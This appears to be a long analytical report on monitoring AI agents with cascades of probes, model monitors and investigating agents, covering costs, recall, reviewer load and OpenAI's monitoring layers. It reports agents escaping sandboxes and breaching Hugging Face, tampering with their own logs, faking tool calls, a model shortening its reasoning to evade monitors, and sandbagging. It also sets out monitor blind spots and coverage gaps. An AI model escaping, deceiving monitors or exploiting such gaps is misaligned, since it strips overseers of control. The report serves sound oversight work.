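The cascade raises about 29 alerts a day, and 30% of them are real. Reviewing them all takes 14 hours. A single monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate raised 1,009 alerts a day, but the company's reviewers had time for only 320, so they opened about 3 real ones. The cascade's recall is lower, at 85.5%, but reviewers can open every alert it raises.

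The same 20 reviewers can also oversee many more agents. When the company's agents ran 800,000 sessions a day, it needed another 140 reviewers to keep up with the single monitor's alerts. With the cascade, those sessions would produce 228 alerts and require 114 hours of review, or 71% of the existing team's capacity.

Each monitor that can dismiss sessions lowers recall, because every one of them has to pass a bad session on before it reaches a person. Suppose the investigating agent dismisses three-quarters of the false alerts but also 5% of the real ones. It would save the team about 8 hours a day and miss a real problem every two or three days. With 146 hours to spare, the company would do better to have the agent write up all 29 alerts and dismiss none. The company could also loosen the probe to 99% recall and 5% false positives, which would send far more sessions to the second monitor.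 Overall recall would rise to 89%, and reviewers would have 109 alerts, or about 54 hours of work.

### When both monitors make the same mistakes

The 2% figure has to come from tests on sessions that the probe flags, because these are much harder to judge than ordinary ones. For example, an agent that is testing the company's defences with permission may look like an attacker in both its activations and its text. If the second monitor makes the same mistakes as the probe, it dismisses none of the 1,000 false alarms, and the reviewers again have about 500 hours of work a day.

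The truth is probably somewhere in between. Let q be the share of the probe's false alarms that also fool the second monitor every time, while it wrongly passes on 2% of the rest:

false alerts = 1,000 × (q + (1 − q) × 0.02)

The team has time to review about 311 false alerts a day, and it reaches that limit when q is about 30%. The two monitors can therefore share a fair number of errors, but not most of them, before the reviewers run out of time.

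Overall recall falls less when both monitors miss the same bad sessions, because the probe's misses then remove fewer of the sessions that the second monitor would have caught. If the second monitor would have missed every bad session that the probe misses, overall recall could be as high as 90%.

The best way to avoid shared errors is to give the monitors different evidence. Two monitors that use the same model and read the same text will often make the same mistake, whereas a network log records where data went no matter how suspicious the transcript looks. An organisation also has to test the whole cascade, because testing one component can't show how its errors combine with those of the others. In April, Anthropic amended its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) to clarify that its red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, had covered one key component of its training monitor rather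 than the full system.

### What a cascade costs to run

The cost of monitoring is easiest to express as a share of the computing power that the monitored agents use. Suppose a probe costs 0.5% of that and a full reading by a capable model costs 50%. Reading is cheaper than writing because a model can process existing text many tokens at a time. Reading every session would then cost 50%. If the model reads only the 1% that the probe flags, the total is:

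0.5% + 1% × 50% = 1%

The company can spend some of this saving on a better second monitor. According to *AI safety at the frontier*, a monitor about as capable as the model it watches can double the cost of inference (running the model). In the cascade, such a monitor would raise the total only from 1% to 1.5%, which may be worth it for a stronger model. OpenAI found that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those built on two related models, Terra and Luna, although part of the advantage came from a prompt OpenAI had tuned for Sol.

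A company that rents its model usually can't see its activations, so it has to use a small language model as its first monitor. If the small model cost 3% instead of 0.5%, the cascade would cost 3.5%, still a small fraction of the price of reading everything with the larger model.

The company might also send a random 5% of the sessions that the probe doesn't flag to the second monitor:

0.5% + 1% × 50% + 99% × 5% × 50% ≈ 3.5%

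This adds 4,950 sessions a day. At the same 2% error rate, they would produce 99 more false alerts a day, for a daily total of about 128 alerts and 64 hours of review. In return, the company would catch one extra bad session every 44 days.

Sending random sessions to the second monitor is very inefficient if the probe works as expected. But if agents begin to misbehave in a way that the probe can't detect at all, only the random sessions can give the second monitor examples of it. Each bad session then has a 4.5% chance of raising an alert, so an incident of 20 sessions has a 60% chance of raising at least one, and an incident of 100 sessions has a 99% chance.

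The 99 extra false alerts are probably an overestimate too, because most sessions the probe doesn't flag are routine. If the second monitor wrongly flagged 0.2% of them, there would be only about 10 extra false alerts. An error rate of 2% on sessions the probe flags and 0.2% on the others would also suggest that the two monitors make some of the same mistakes.

### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI described its own cascade on October 29, 2026. NDTV Profit gives a detailed account of its layers:

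| Layer | Monitor | Evidence it uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes | The model's internal activity |
| 1 | Model-based monitor | Recent conversation, reasoning and tool use |
| 2 | Investigating agents | All available transcripts of the agent, the purpose of the test, and the results of code they run themselves |
| 3 | Automated investigation, for sensitive workloads | Network logs, system telemetry and earlier incidents |

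OpenAI tunes its probes to catch as much as possible, even if that causes false alarms. It also passes on a random 5% of what the probes don't flag, because it is still assessing whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

Some of OpenAI's riskiest traffic skips the probes and goes straight to layer 1. This includes frontier reinforcement learning and internal use of Codex, the company's coding agent. NDTV Profit attributes the bypass to the sensitivity of the probes, presumably because they would flag too much. A probe that flags most of a workload saves little, but skipping it means OpenAI has to pay to have all of that traffic read.

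That may help explain why OpenAI's overhead, which it estimated in August at roughly 20%, is so much higher than 1%. If OpenAI's monitors cost the same as the invented company's, a 20% overhead would mean that a capable model was reading about 39% of the traffic. The estimate predates the October description, so the overhead may be different now.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI won't charge customers for this monitoring, but it hasn't disclosed how much of its computing it monitors. If it monitored a quarter of the total, the 20% overhead would be 5% of the company's computing. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, quoted by thezvi, said the company had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring systems.

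Layer 2 has separate agents for security and alignment. The security agent looks for events that may need someone to intervene, such as an escape from a sandbox, the isolated environment an agent runs in. The alignment agent looks for behaviour that researchers should study. This split sensibly keeps research questions out of an urgent queue. However, OpenAI used to treat misalignment largely as a research question, even when it needed a faster response, and software now makes much of the judgment about which cases are urgent.

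For frontier training and Codex, layer 1 checks an agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. High-priority alerts typically reach staff within another 15 minutes, so an alert would usually reach them within about 45 minutes of a bad action, if the first check catches it.

By late October, OpenAI had only partly automated its 30-minute rule for severe alerts. Some critical alerts could pause a workload automatically, but OpenAI was still working on a safeguard that would pause the workload whenever nobody had dismissed the alert in time. False alarms also remain a problem, even after four layers of monitoring. OpenAI has turned off paging for internal Codex traffic, although its monitors read all of it.

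OpenAI has extended its monitoring since the summer. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published in November 2026, describes monitoring of frontier models in most internal and external deployments, including every internal deployment that uses tools. OpenAI's staff don't routinely review alerts from outside customers. Where the product allows it, the system can pause a conversation and show the user what it found, and business customers can send alerts to their own security teams.

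### Cheaper classifiers at Anthropic, rising costs at Google

Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of its real-time classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a lightweight check on all traffic and a heavier analysis only on the small share it flags. If the heavier analysis would still add 23% overhead when run on all traffic, it can be running on at most 1 ÷ 23, or about 4.3%, of that traffic.

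This is good evidence that a first check that uses little compute can greatly reduce the total compute needed. *AI safety at the frontier* adds that combining probes and classifiers can also reduce errors, as one would expect if the two make different mistakes. The result is weaker evidence about review hours, because these classifiers can block an answer without human review, so a false alarm means a customer gets no answer but doesn't take up half an hour of a reviewer's time.

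In June 2026, Google DeepMind published a roadmap for monitoring its own agents, which write code and act on internal systems. Srikumar and Nguyen quote its warning that "it will take increasingly costly measures to contain and oversee them."

The invented company's costs show how this could happen even if monitors don't become more expensive. Suppose 20% of its sessions become risky enough to need a full reading, while the other 80% go through the cascade:

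20% × 50% + 80% × 1% = 10.8%

The risky sessions account for almost all of the cost. As a company gives its agents more access to important systems, its overhead will approach the cost of reading everything.

### OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI tested its improved monitors by replaying the behaviour it recorded during the Hugging Face incident. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. During the actual incident in July, OpenAI didn't detect the suspicious activity until six days after the attack ended. The company believes responders would have had time to intervene "well before our models were able to access external services", according to the Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

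The dates suggest that the warning would have come after some agents were already on the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents first reached the public internet on July 8. On July 9, two agents took control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes, and one then got past the network controls. A warning a little over 30 hours before the attack began on July 11 fits an escape on July 9 better than one on July 8. Agents had therefore probably been online for about a day by the time of the warning, which would still have been early enough for responders to stop the attack.

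The result is OpenAI's own, and Diario TI points out that nobody has published an independent validation. OpenAI improved its monitors after studying this incident, so the replay doesn't show how well they would do against something new. A fairer test would tune a monitor on the message board from May and then run it on the one from July, which worked differently.

No replay can show whether staff would have acted on the warning, which they failed to do on June 27.

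The escape that OpenAI's monitors flagged within 15 minutes in September is better evidence, because it happened during a live training run. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on October 1. But the public doesn't know how many other escapes the monitors missed, if any. Monitors that catch only half of all escapes would still have had an even chance of catching this one.

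OpenAI hasn't published detection rates from its tests on synthetic attacks or its audits of current internal traffic, so outsiders can't put its figures into the formulas for the invented company.

### What better monitors mean for collection

Automated monitors greatly weaken the objection that nobody will read broad records. The invented company's staff can read 0.064% of its sessions in full, but its monitor cascade can scan all of them, leaving people only 29 a day to review.

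A language model can also search for failures that nobody has defined in advance. OpenAI has described a method in which reasoning models read real conversations and look in the users' reactions for signs that something went wrong, even if the users didn't realise it. For example, a user might rephrase the same request three times and then give up. This method works only if the company has kept the user's side of the conversation.

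Cascades also make it safer to collect more kinds of evidence. When the invented company gave network records their own monitor, the extra alerts crowded out better ones. If an investigating agent consults the records only for sessions that other monitors have flagged, the records create no new alerts and may help the agent dismiss false ones. OpenAI uses network logs this way in layer 3. A company still has to collect the logs for every session, because it doesn't know in advance which ones the agent will consult.

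Better monitors also make old records more useful, because a company can scan the records again. The invented company's cascade misses 1.45 bad sessions a day, or about 529 a year. Suppose that after a year the company gets a new monitor that can find half of the missed sessions. It will find about 265 if the company has kept all its records, but only about 22 if the company has kept just the last 30 days.

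The main expense is the second scan. At $5 per million tokens, a very capable monitor would cost about $9.1 million to run on the year's 1.825 trillion tokens. If a cheap text monitor at 10 cents per million tokens first picked out 1%, the total would be:

$182,500 + $91,250 ≈ $274,000

That is roughly $1,000 for each bad session found, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how many of those sessions are serious.

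Reviewers would also need time. At the cascade's false positive rate of 0.02%, the year's 36.5 million sessions would produce about 7,300 false alerts. Reviewing these and the 265 real alerts would take all the team's spare time for 26 days. Software could shorten this by removing alerts that reviewers dismissed the first time.

A probe needs more compute in this search unless the company has saved the activations. The company could spend less by storing an embedding of each session, which is a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A list of 1,000 numbers takes up about 2 kilobytes, 1% of the space of the transcript. OpenAI's LASER method combines simple classifiers on embeddings with reasoning models to choose the most useful data for safety evaluations. A company could search old sessions similarly, although one embedding of a 50,000-token session would probably lose the detail of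 a single bad step.

Old records can also help a company test new models. OpenAI takes past conversations with identifying details removed and has different models continue them from the same point. For agents, another language model simulates the tools' responses, using a snapshot of the code and the recorded tool calls and results. A log of actions alone wouldn't be enough for this. The simulation is imperfect, so a model may notice inconsistencies, suspect a test, and behave differently.

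Good live monitoring arguably makes old records less valuable, because it leaves fewer problems to find. If the invented company's cascade had a recall of 99%, it would miss only about 37 bad sessions a year. The same $274,000 search would find about 18 of them, at roughly $15,000 each. But the company can measure recall only for problems it knows how to recognise, so the 99% figure wouldn't cover messages like the "zz" ones in the Hugging Face attack until someone had noticed them.

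## What limits remain when monitors do the reading

A cascade lets 20 people oversee 100,000 sessions a day, but bad actions can still get past it. The Indian Express lists four ways that METR's per-action monitor could fail. An action may fall outside the monitor's criteria, it may never reach the monitor, the monitor may miss it, or a human reviewer may wrongly clear it. These failures compound. If the invented company got each step right 90% of the time, it would stop only about two-thirds of bad actions:

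0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 66%

A company can correct some of these failures afterwards, but only if it has kept the right records.

### Long transcripts and extra fields

Language models generally get worse at finding a detail as the text around it gets longer. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) hid one fact in a text and asked a question that shared almost no words with that fact. For example, the text might say that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question would ask which character has been to Dresden. GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short texts but 69.7% on texts of 32,000 tokens. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) tested 18 models on several tasks, including questions about a long chat history. On the chat history questions, the models did better with only the relevant passages, about 300 tokens, than with the whole history of about 113,000.

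Neither study tested monitors, and newer models probably handle long texts better. But a monitor's task somewhat resembles the opera house question, because an agent breaking into a website seldom calls it a break-in. Real transcripts can also be far longer than the texts in these tests. According to Semafor, many transcripts from the Hugging Face incident contained millions of tokens.

Engineers can split a long transcript into pieces. If the invented company cut each session into 10 pieces of 5,000 tokens, its monitor would find it easier to spot a problem that sits in one piece, such as an agent copying a password to the wrong place. It would do much worse when the problem lies in the connection between two distant steps. Two steps at random points in the session would land in the same piece only one time in ten. Splitting also gives the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. If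 it wrongly flagged 0.2% of pieces, and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 2% of sessions:

1 − 0.998¹⁰ ≈ 2%

Summaries can help a monitor connect steps that are far apart in a transcript. *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents* (Kale, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several monitor designs on transcripts in which some agents secretly pursued a harmful side task. One design read the transcript piece by piece and carried its findings forward, while another summarised the pieces and judged the summaries. A hybrid of the two consistently beat the existing designs and let weaker models reliably monitor stronger agents. Giving the monitor more information about the agent helped less than the researchers had expected.

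A 2,000-token summary of a 50,000-token session is 4% of the original length, so the summarising model may omit details that matter. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, found AI-written analysis of the transcripts "often missing key details", according to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents attack on Hugging Face* (2026). A company needs the original transcript to correct these omissions.

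An extra field can also make a monitor worse. Diario TI reports a finding by METR about an incident involving Claude Mythos 5. The monitor flagged about 50% of the model's actions when it couldn't see the chain of thought, but only about 1% when it could. The reasoning may have contained a justification that the monitor accepted. For an incident of 20 actions, if the flags were independent, a monitor with the reasoning would have an 18% chance of flagging at least one:

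1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

Without the reasoning, the monitor would almost certainly flag one. This is a single incident, and it goes against OpenAI's broader finding that reasoning helps monitors. It is a good argument for storing reasoning and actions as separate fields, so that one monitor can read both and another only the actions. The company would then investigate any session that either monitor flagged, which would also produce more false alarms. The reasoning would still be worth keeping, because an investigator would want to read the justification.

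### Monitors with the same blind spots

Developers often monitor their agents with their own models, and related models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer shared more errors, but so did larger and more accurate models from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves. These studies didn't use agent transcripts, so the exact figures may not apply to monitors.

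Suppose the invented company's model-based monitor misses 10% of the bad sessions it reads. A second model with the same recall would reduce that to 1% if the two made their mistakes independently. If it also missed 60% of the sessions that the first one missed, the pair would still miss 6%. The company would do better with a monitor that reads only network records and catches just half of all bad sessions, as long as its mistakes were unrelated to the first monitor's:

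10% × 50% = 5%

Network records help because they contain the destination and amount of data regardless of the agent's explanation, and because a log kept by another machine can be harder for agents to alter. The Indian Express reports that roughly one in five agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with their own activity records. This category is presumably broader than the faked tool calls that METR found in 7% of transcripts.

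The company could automatically match the network log against the transcript, because every outside connection in the log should correspond to a tool call. At 100 connections per session and 100 bytes per connection, the network log would take up 1 gigabyte a day, compared with 20 gigabytes for the text. The check wouldn't catch an agent that sends stolen data through a service it is allowed to use and logs the call honestly.

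A monitor is also unlikely to flag behaviour that nobody built it to notice. Arora told The Indian Express that an AI overseer "rarely gets clear, specific instructions on what to look for". He named four kinds of behaviour that current systems are particularly likely to miss, and each calls for a different record:

| Behaviour | Record that would help to reveal it |
|---|---|
| Slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic | Several weeks of history for the same agent or account |
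| Coordination that only shows at the level of the group | Identifiers that link messages and files across sessions |
| An agent editing its own logs | A second copy that the agent can't reach |
| An authorised tool used for an unintended purpose | The user's instructions and the reason for each permission |

Arora also warns that an agent can gradually gain tools until it is doing much more than anyone approved. A company could notice this if it recorded who granted each new permission and when. A monitor that starts afresh with every session would miss the change, because it would see only an agent using the tools it has.

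Some problems can be found only by a monitor that looks at the whole system. Boston and colleagues used one to check how the parts of their auditing system fitted together, and it found the same broken connection in every run. Monitors that compared the runs had found only the scattered consequences of such broken connections.

### Less readable reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought gives monitors less evidence of misbehaviour than the chains of thought of earlier OpenAI models. The finding comes from Astra's system card, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, quotes the card at length.

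OpenAI compared three monitors. The reasoning-only monitor received the inputs and the reasoning, the action-only monitor received the inputs, outputs and tool calls, and the third received both the reasoning and the actions, as OpenAI's production monitors do. The reasoning-only monitor caught less misbehaviour by Astra than by earlier models, partly because Astra writes less before it acts. The action-only monitor did better on Astra than on earlier models.

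OpenAI also measured how well its models can control how they write their reasoning. It wants this ability to be low, because a model that can't control its reasoning probably can't disguise it. For chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking controlled its reasoning successfully in only 1.7% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%, but Astra did so in 60.9%. When Astra knew that a monitor was reading its reasoning, it sometimes shortened that reasoning disproportionately while misbehaving, and it occasionally evaded monitors that saw only the reasoning.

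OpenAI gave Astra a secret mathematical task to complete alongside its main one, and a monitor that saw everything always detected the extra work. OpenAI concluded that Astra probably can't hide complex reasoning inside ordinary text. The UK's AI Security Institute couldn't complete its own tests of Astra as an agent, so there is less outside evidence on how the model might evade monitors in practice.

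OpenAI has replied to concerns about these results that reasoning is only one layer of protection. In the system card, it calls the model's underlying alignment the main safeguard for large-scale external use and describes monitoring as "an additional layer of protection". It also lists monitoring alongside alignment, sandboxing and safeguards that block dangerous requests. Tomek Korbak, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, added that its production monitors see both reasoning and actions and "still work reliably".

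This is a reasonable answer for destructive acts, which an agent usually can't carry out without a tool call. It is much weaker for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, because a deliberate failure can look just like a genuine one. OpenAI admits that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging by Astra. The commentary also points out that OpenAI relied on Astra's chain of thought for key evidence that the model is aligned. If monitoring becomes less reliable, so does the evidence for alignment, which is supposed to be the most important safeguard.

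The commentary expresses more doubt than OpenAI that Astra's inability to hide its reasoning limits the danger. It compares the chain of thought to a revolutionary's notebook that the secret police may read. The revolutionary can still use it to write down train times while leaving out the plot. Similarly, an agent could write out the innocent parts of a harmful task and leave out the incriminating parts.

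OpenAI attributes the decline to Astra's greater capabilities. According to the commentary, the drop is too large for that explanation alone. One possible cause is recurrent depth, the repeated use of the same layers, as in the looped models that Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang tested. OpenAI says Astra uses only a little recurrent depth and that the effect on monitoring is minimal. Whatever the cause, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki has written that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing", where CoT stands for chain of thought.

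This makes it more important to collect tool inputs, results and network logs, since the reasoning may no longer show what happened between them. Astra tends to shorten its reasoning, so the length could become a warning sign, and a company can record the number of reasoning tokens for each step in a few bytes. But short reasoning is also normal on easy tasks, so an investigator would need records of similar tasks for comparison. To look for sandbagging, she would need results from many tests, because a model that fails an easy question after solving harder ones of the same kind deserves a closer look.

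OpenAI is also investigating monitors that read activations. This gives a company another reason to keep the exact transcripts and model versions, since it would need both to recompute the activations.

### Intended and achieved coverage

According to Diario TI, Google DeepMind's roadmap proposes measuring monitoring by its coverage, detection ability and response time. Coverage can be harder to measure than it sounds, because a company may know how much traffic it intends to monitor without knowing how much its monitors actually read.

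*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an outside test of those systems that ran from July 21 to August 11. Rein works at METR and Kaufman at Redwood Research. They had access to OpenAI's code, monitor prompts and internal documents, and interviewed about a dozen of its researchers and engineers. They gave OpenAI their full findings in a 61-page report, but only a summary is public.

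On paper, OpenAI monitored nearly all internal use of Codex. Cross (2026), in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring*, reports that 99.2% of this traffic was eligible for monitoring. But Diario TI reports that about 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unchecked between May and July. If both figures apply to the same period, OpenAI's monitors may have read only about 89% of the total:

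99.2% × 90% ≈ 89%

Intended coverage was lower at OpenAI. Rein and Kaufman estimated that OpenAI's monitoring was meant to cover between 75% and 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. Cross specifies that this estimate is very uncertain and is for traffic through the Responses API, which lets software send requests to OpenAI's models.

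A similar gap at the invented company would leave 10,000 sessions a day unread for three months. If bad sessions were spread evenly, about 92 of them would go unread, and the company's cascade would have caught about 79 of those if it had read them. The company could still find those 79 if it had kept the transcripts. The unread sessions would contain 46 billion tokens, which a cheap monitor could read for $4,600 at 10 cents per million tokens. With 30-day retention, the company could recover only the last third of the unread sessions.

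Noticing the gap on the first day would be better, and the company can do that by comparing the number of sessions run with the number monitors read. Each time a monitor reads a session, it should leave a short entry with the session's identifier, the monitor's version and the fields it received. If the harness started 100,000 sessions and the monitor left 90,000 entries, something is wrong. The harness's own count may be incomplete if employees run agents elsewhere, so the company should also check it against an independent figure, such as its bill for computing power.

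Even when traffic reaches the monitors, testers have gotten past them. OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI also had the right to redact the public summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it removed.

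By late October, OpenAI said it monitored all internal Codex traffic, as well as every reinforcement learning run, evaluation and tool-using deployment of models at least as capable as Astra. The outside test covered the system only as it stood on July 21, so we can't tell from Rein and Kaufman's estimates how closely OpenAI meets this wider commitment.

### Alerts at night and the 30-minute rule

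OpenAI's monitors run around the clock, but outside frontier training their alerts reach people only in working hours, and alerts for internal Codex traffic don't page anyone. A 40-hour working week covers 24% of the week. If a monitor raises an alert at 6 p.m. on a Friday, nobody will see it for 63 hours, until someone arrives at 9 a.m. on Monday.

Agents also run outside office hours. In the Hugging Face case, the June 27 alert, the package store's failure on July 4 and the start of the attack on July 11 all fell on Saturdays, and the July 19 alert fell on a Sunday. A company that wants one reviewer on duty at all times needs at least 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and sickness. Staffing alone isn't enough, though, since OpenAI had staff on call on June 27 and they let the evaluation continue.

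OpenAI's newer rule for the most severe alerts is meant to change that decision. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes monitors designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to clear the alert or pause the training run. On June 27, staff needed a reason to stop the evaluation, but this rule would make pausing the default.

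The rule limits damage more than it prevents it. If checks run every 30 minutes, an alert takes 15 minutes to arrive and staff use their full 30 minutes, an agent could work for 75 minutes after its first bad action, or 450 steps at one step every 10 seconds. In those 30 minutes, a reviewer reading 250 words a minute would get through only 7,500 of the 37,500 words in one of the invented company's sessions. She needs an alert that takes her straight to the flagged step, the user's instructions and the matching network entries, so the system has to record the links between them.

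### When activity grows tenfold

The invented company's cascade currently raises 29 alerts a day, which its reviewers can easily handle. Suppose its agents run ten times as many sessions, 1 million a day, of which 100 are bad:

real alerts: 100 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5

false alerts: 999,900 × 0.01 × 0.02 ≈ 200

That makes about 285 alerts, which need 143 of the team's 160 hours, a load of 89%. Covering the night makes the load worse, because three shifts split the 20 people into two teams of seven and one of six. If alerts arrive evenly through the day, the team of six gets about 47.5 hours of work in a shift with 48 hours of reviewing time, so even a small surge would leave severe alerts waiting beyond the 30-minute limit. If activity doubled every six months, the company would reach this load in about 20 months.

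The team could run out of time much sooner if its monitors make the same mistakes. If 5% of the probe's false alarms always fooled the second monitor too, the cascade would raise about 78 alerts a day at today's volume, and a fourfold increase in activity would use up the team's time.

Automatic sorting can reduce the number of findings people have to review. In Boston and colleagues' tests, fixed rules sent 243 of the more serious findings to people and 10,210 minor ones to automated tracking, a 43-fold reduction in human review. But such rules may classify a new kind of problem as minor because they were written before anyone had seen it.

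### Automatic shutdown

A company could also let the monitors stop agents without waiting for a person. OpenAI describes "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" as its end goal. Software can respond in seconds at any hour, and using it avoids the risk that a person will rationalize letting a suspicious evaluation run. A paused agent can usually restart with little loss.

The main objection is false alarms, and the harm they do depends on how much work each one stops. At today's volume, the invented company's cascade raises about 20 false alerts a day. If each paused a single session for half an hour, the company would lose 10 hours of agent time spread over 100,000 sessions, which it would hardly notice. But if all the agents belonged to one large training run and each alert paused the whole run, it could lose up to 10 hours a day. At ten times the activity, the run would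 be paused most of the time, and managers would soon ask someone to turn the shutdown off.

Stopping an agent can also do harm. An agent stopped halfway through moving a customer database may leave it unusable, and an attacker who learns what triggers a shutdown could use it to disrupt the company. Instead of stopping such an agent immediately, the software might cut off outside connections or revoke one permission while the agent finishes safely, then ask a person about the rest.

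Shutdowns during training could also teach models to avoid detection. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) found that a model penalised for reasoning about cheating learned to hide its intent and often kept cheating. A shutdown could have a similar effect if it counts as a failed attempt. Leaving the stopped run out of training doesn't entirely solve this, because the model would still learn from the misbehaviour that the monitors missed.

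Automatic shutdown is therefore easiest to justify when a severe alert pauses one agent and a person decides whether to restart it or stop the wider workload. The software should first save the agent's files, memory and running programs, because a shutdown could otherwise destroy evidence, as resets did during the Hugging Face attack.
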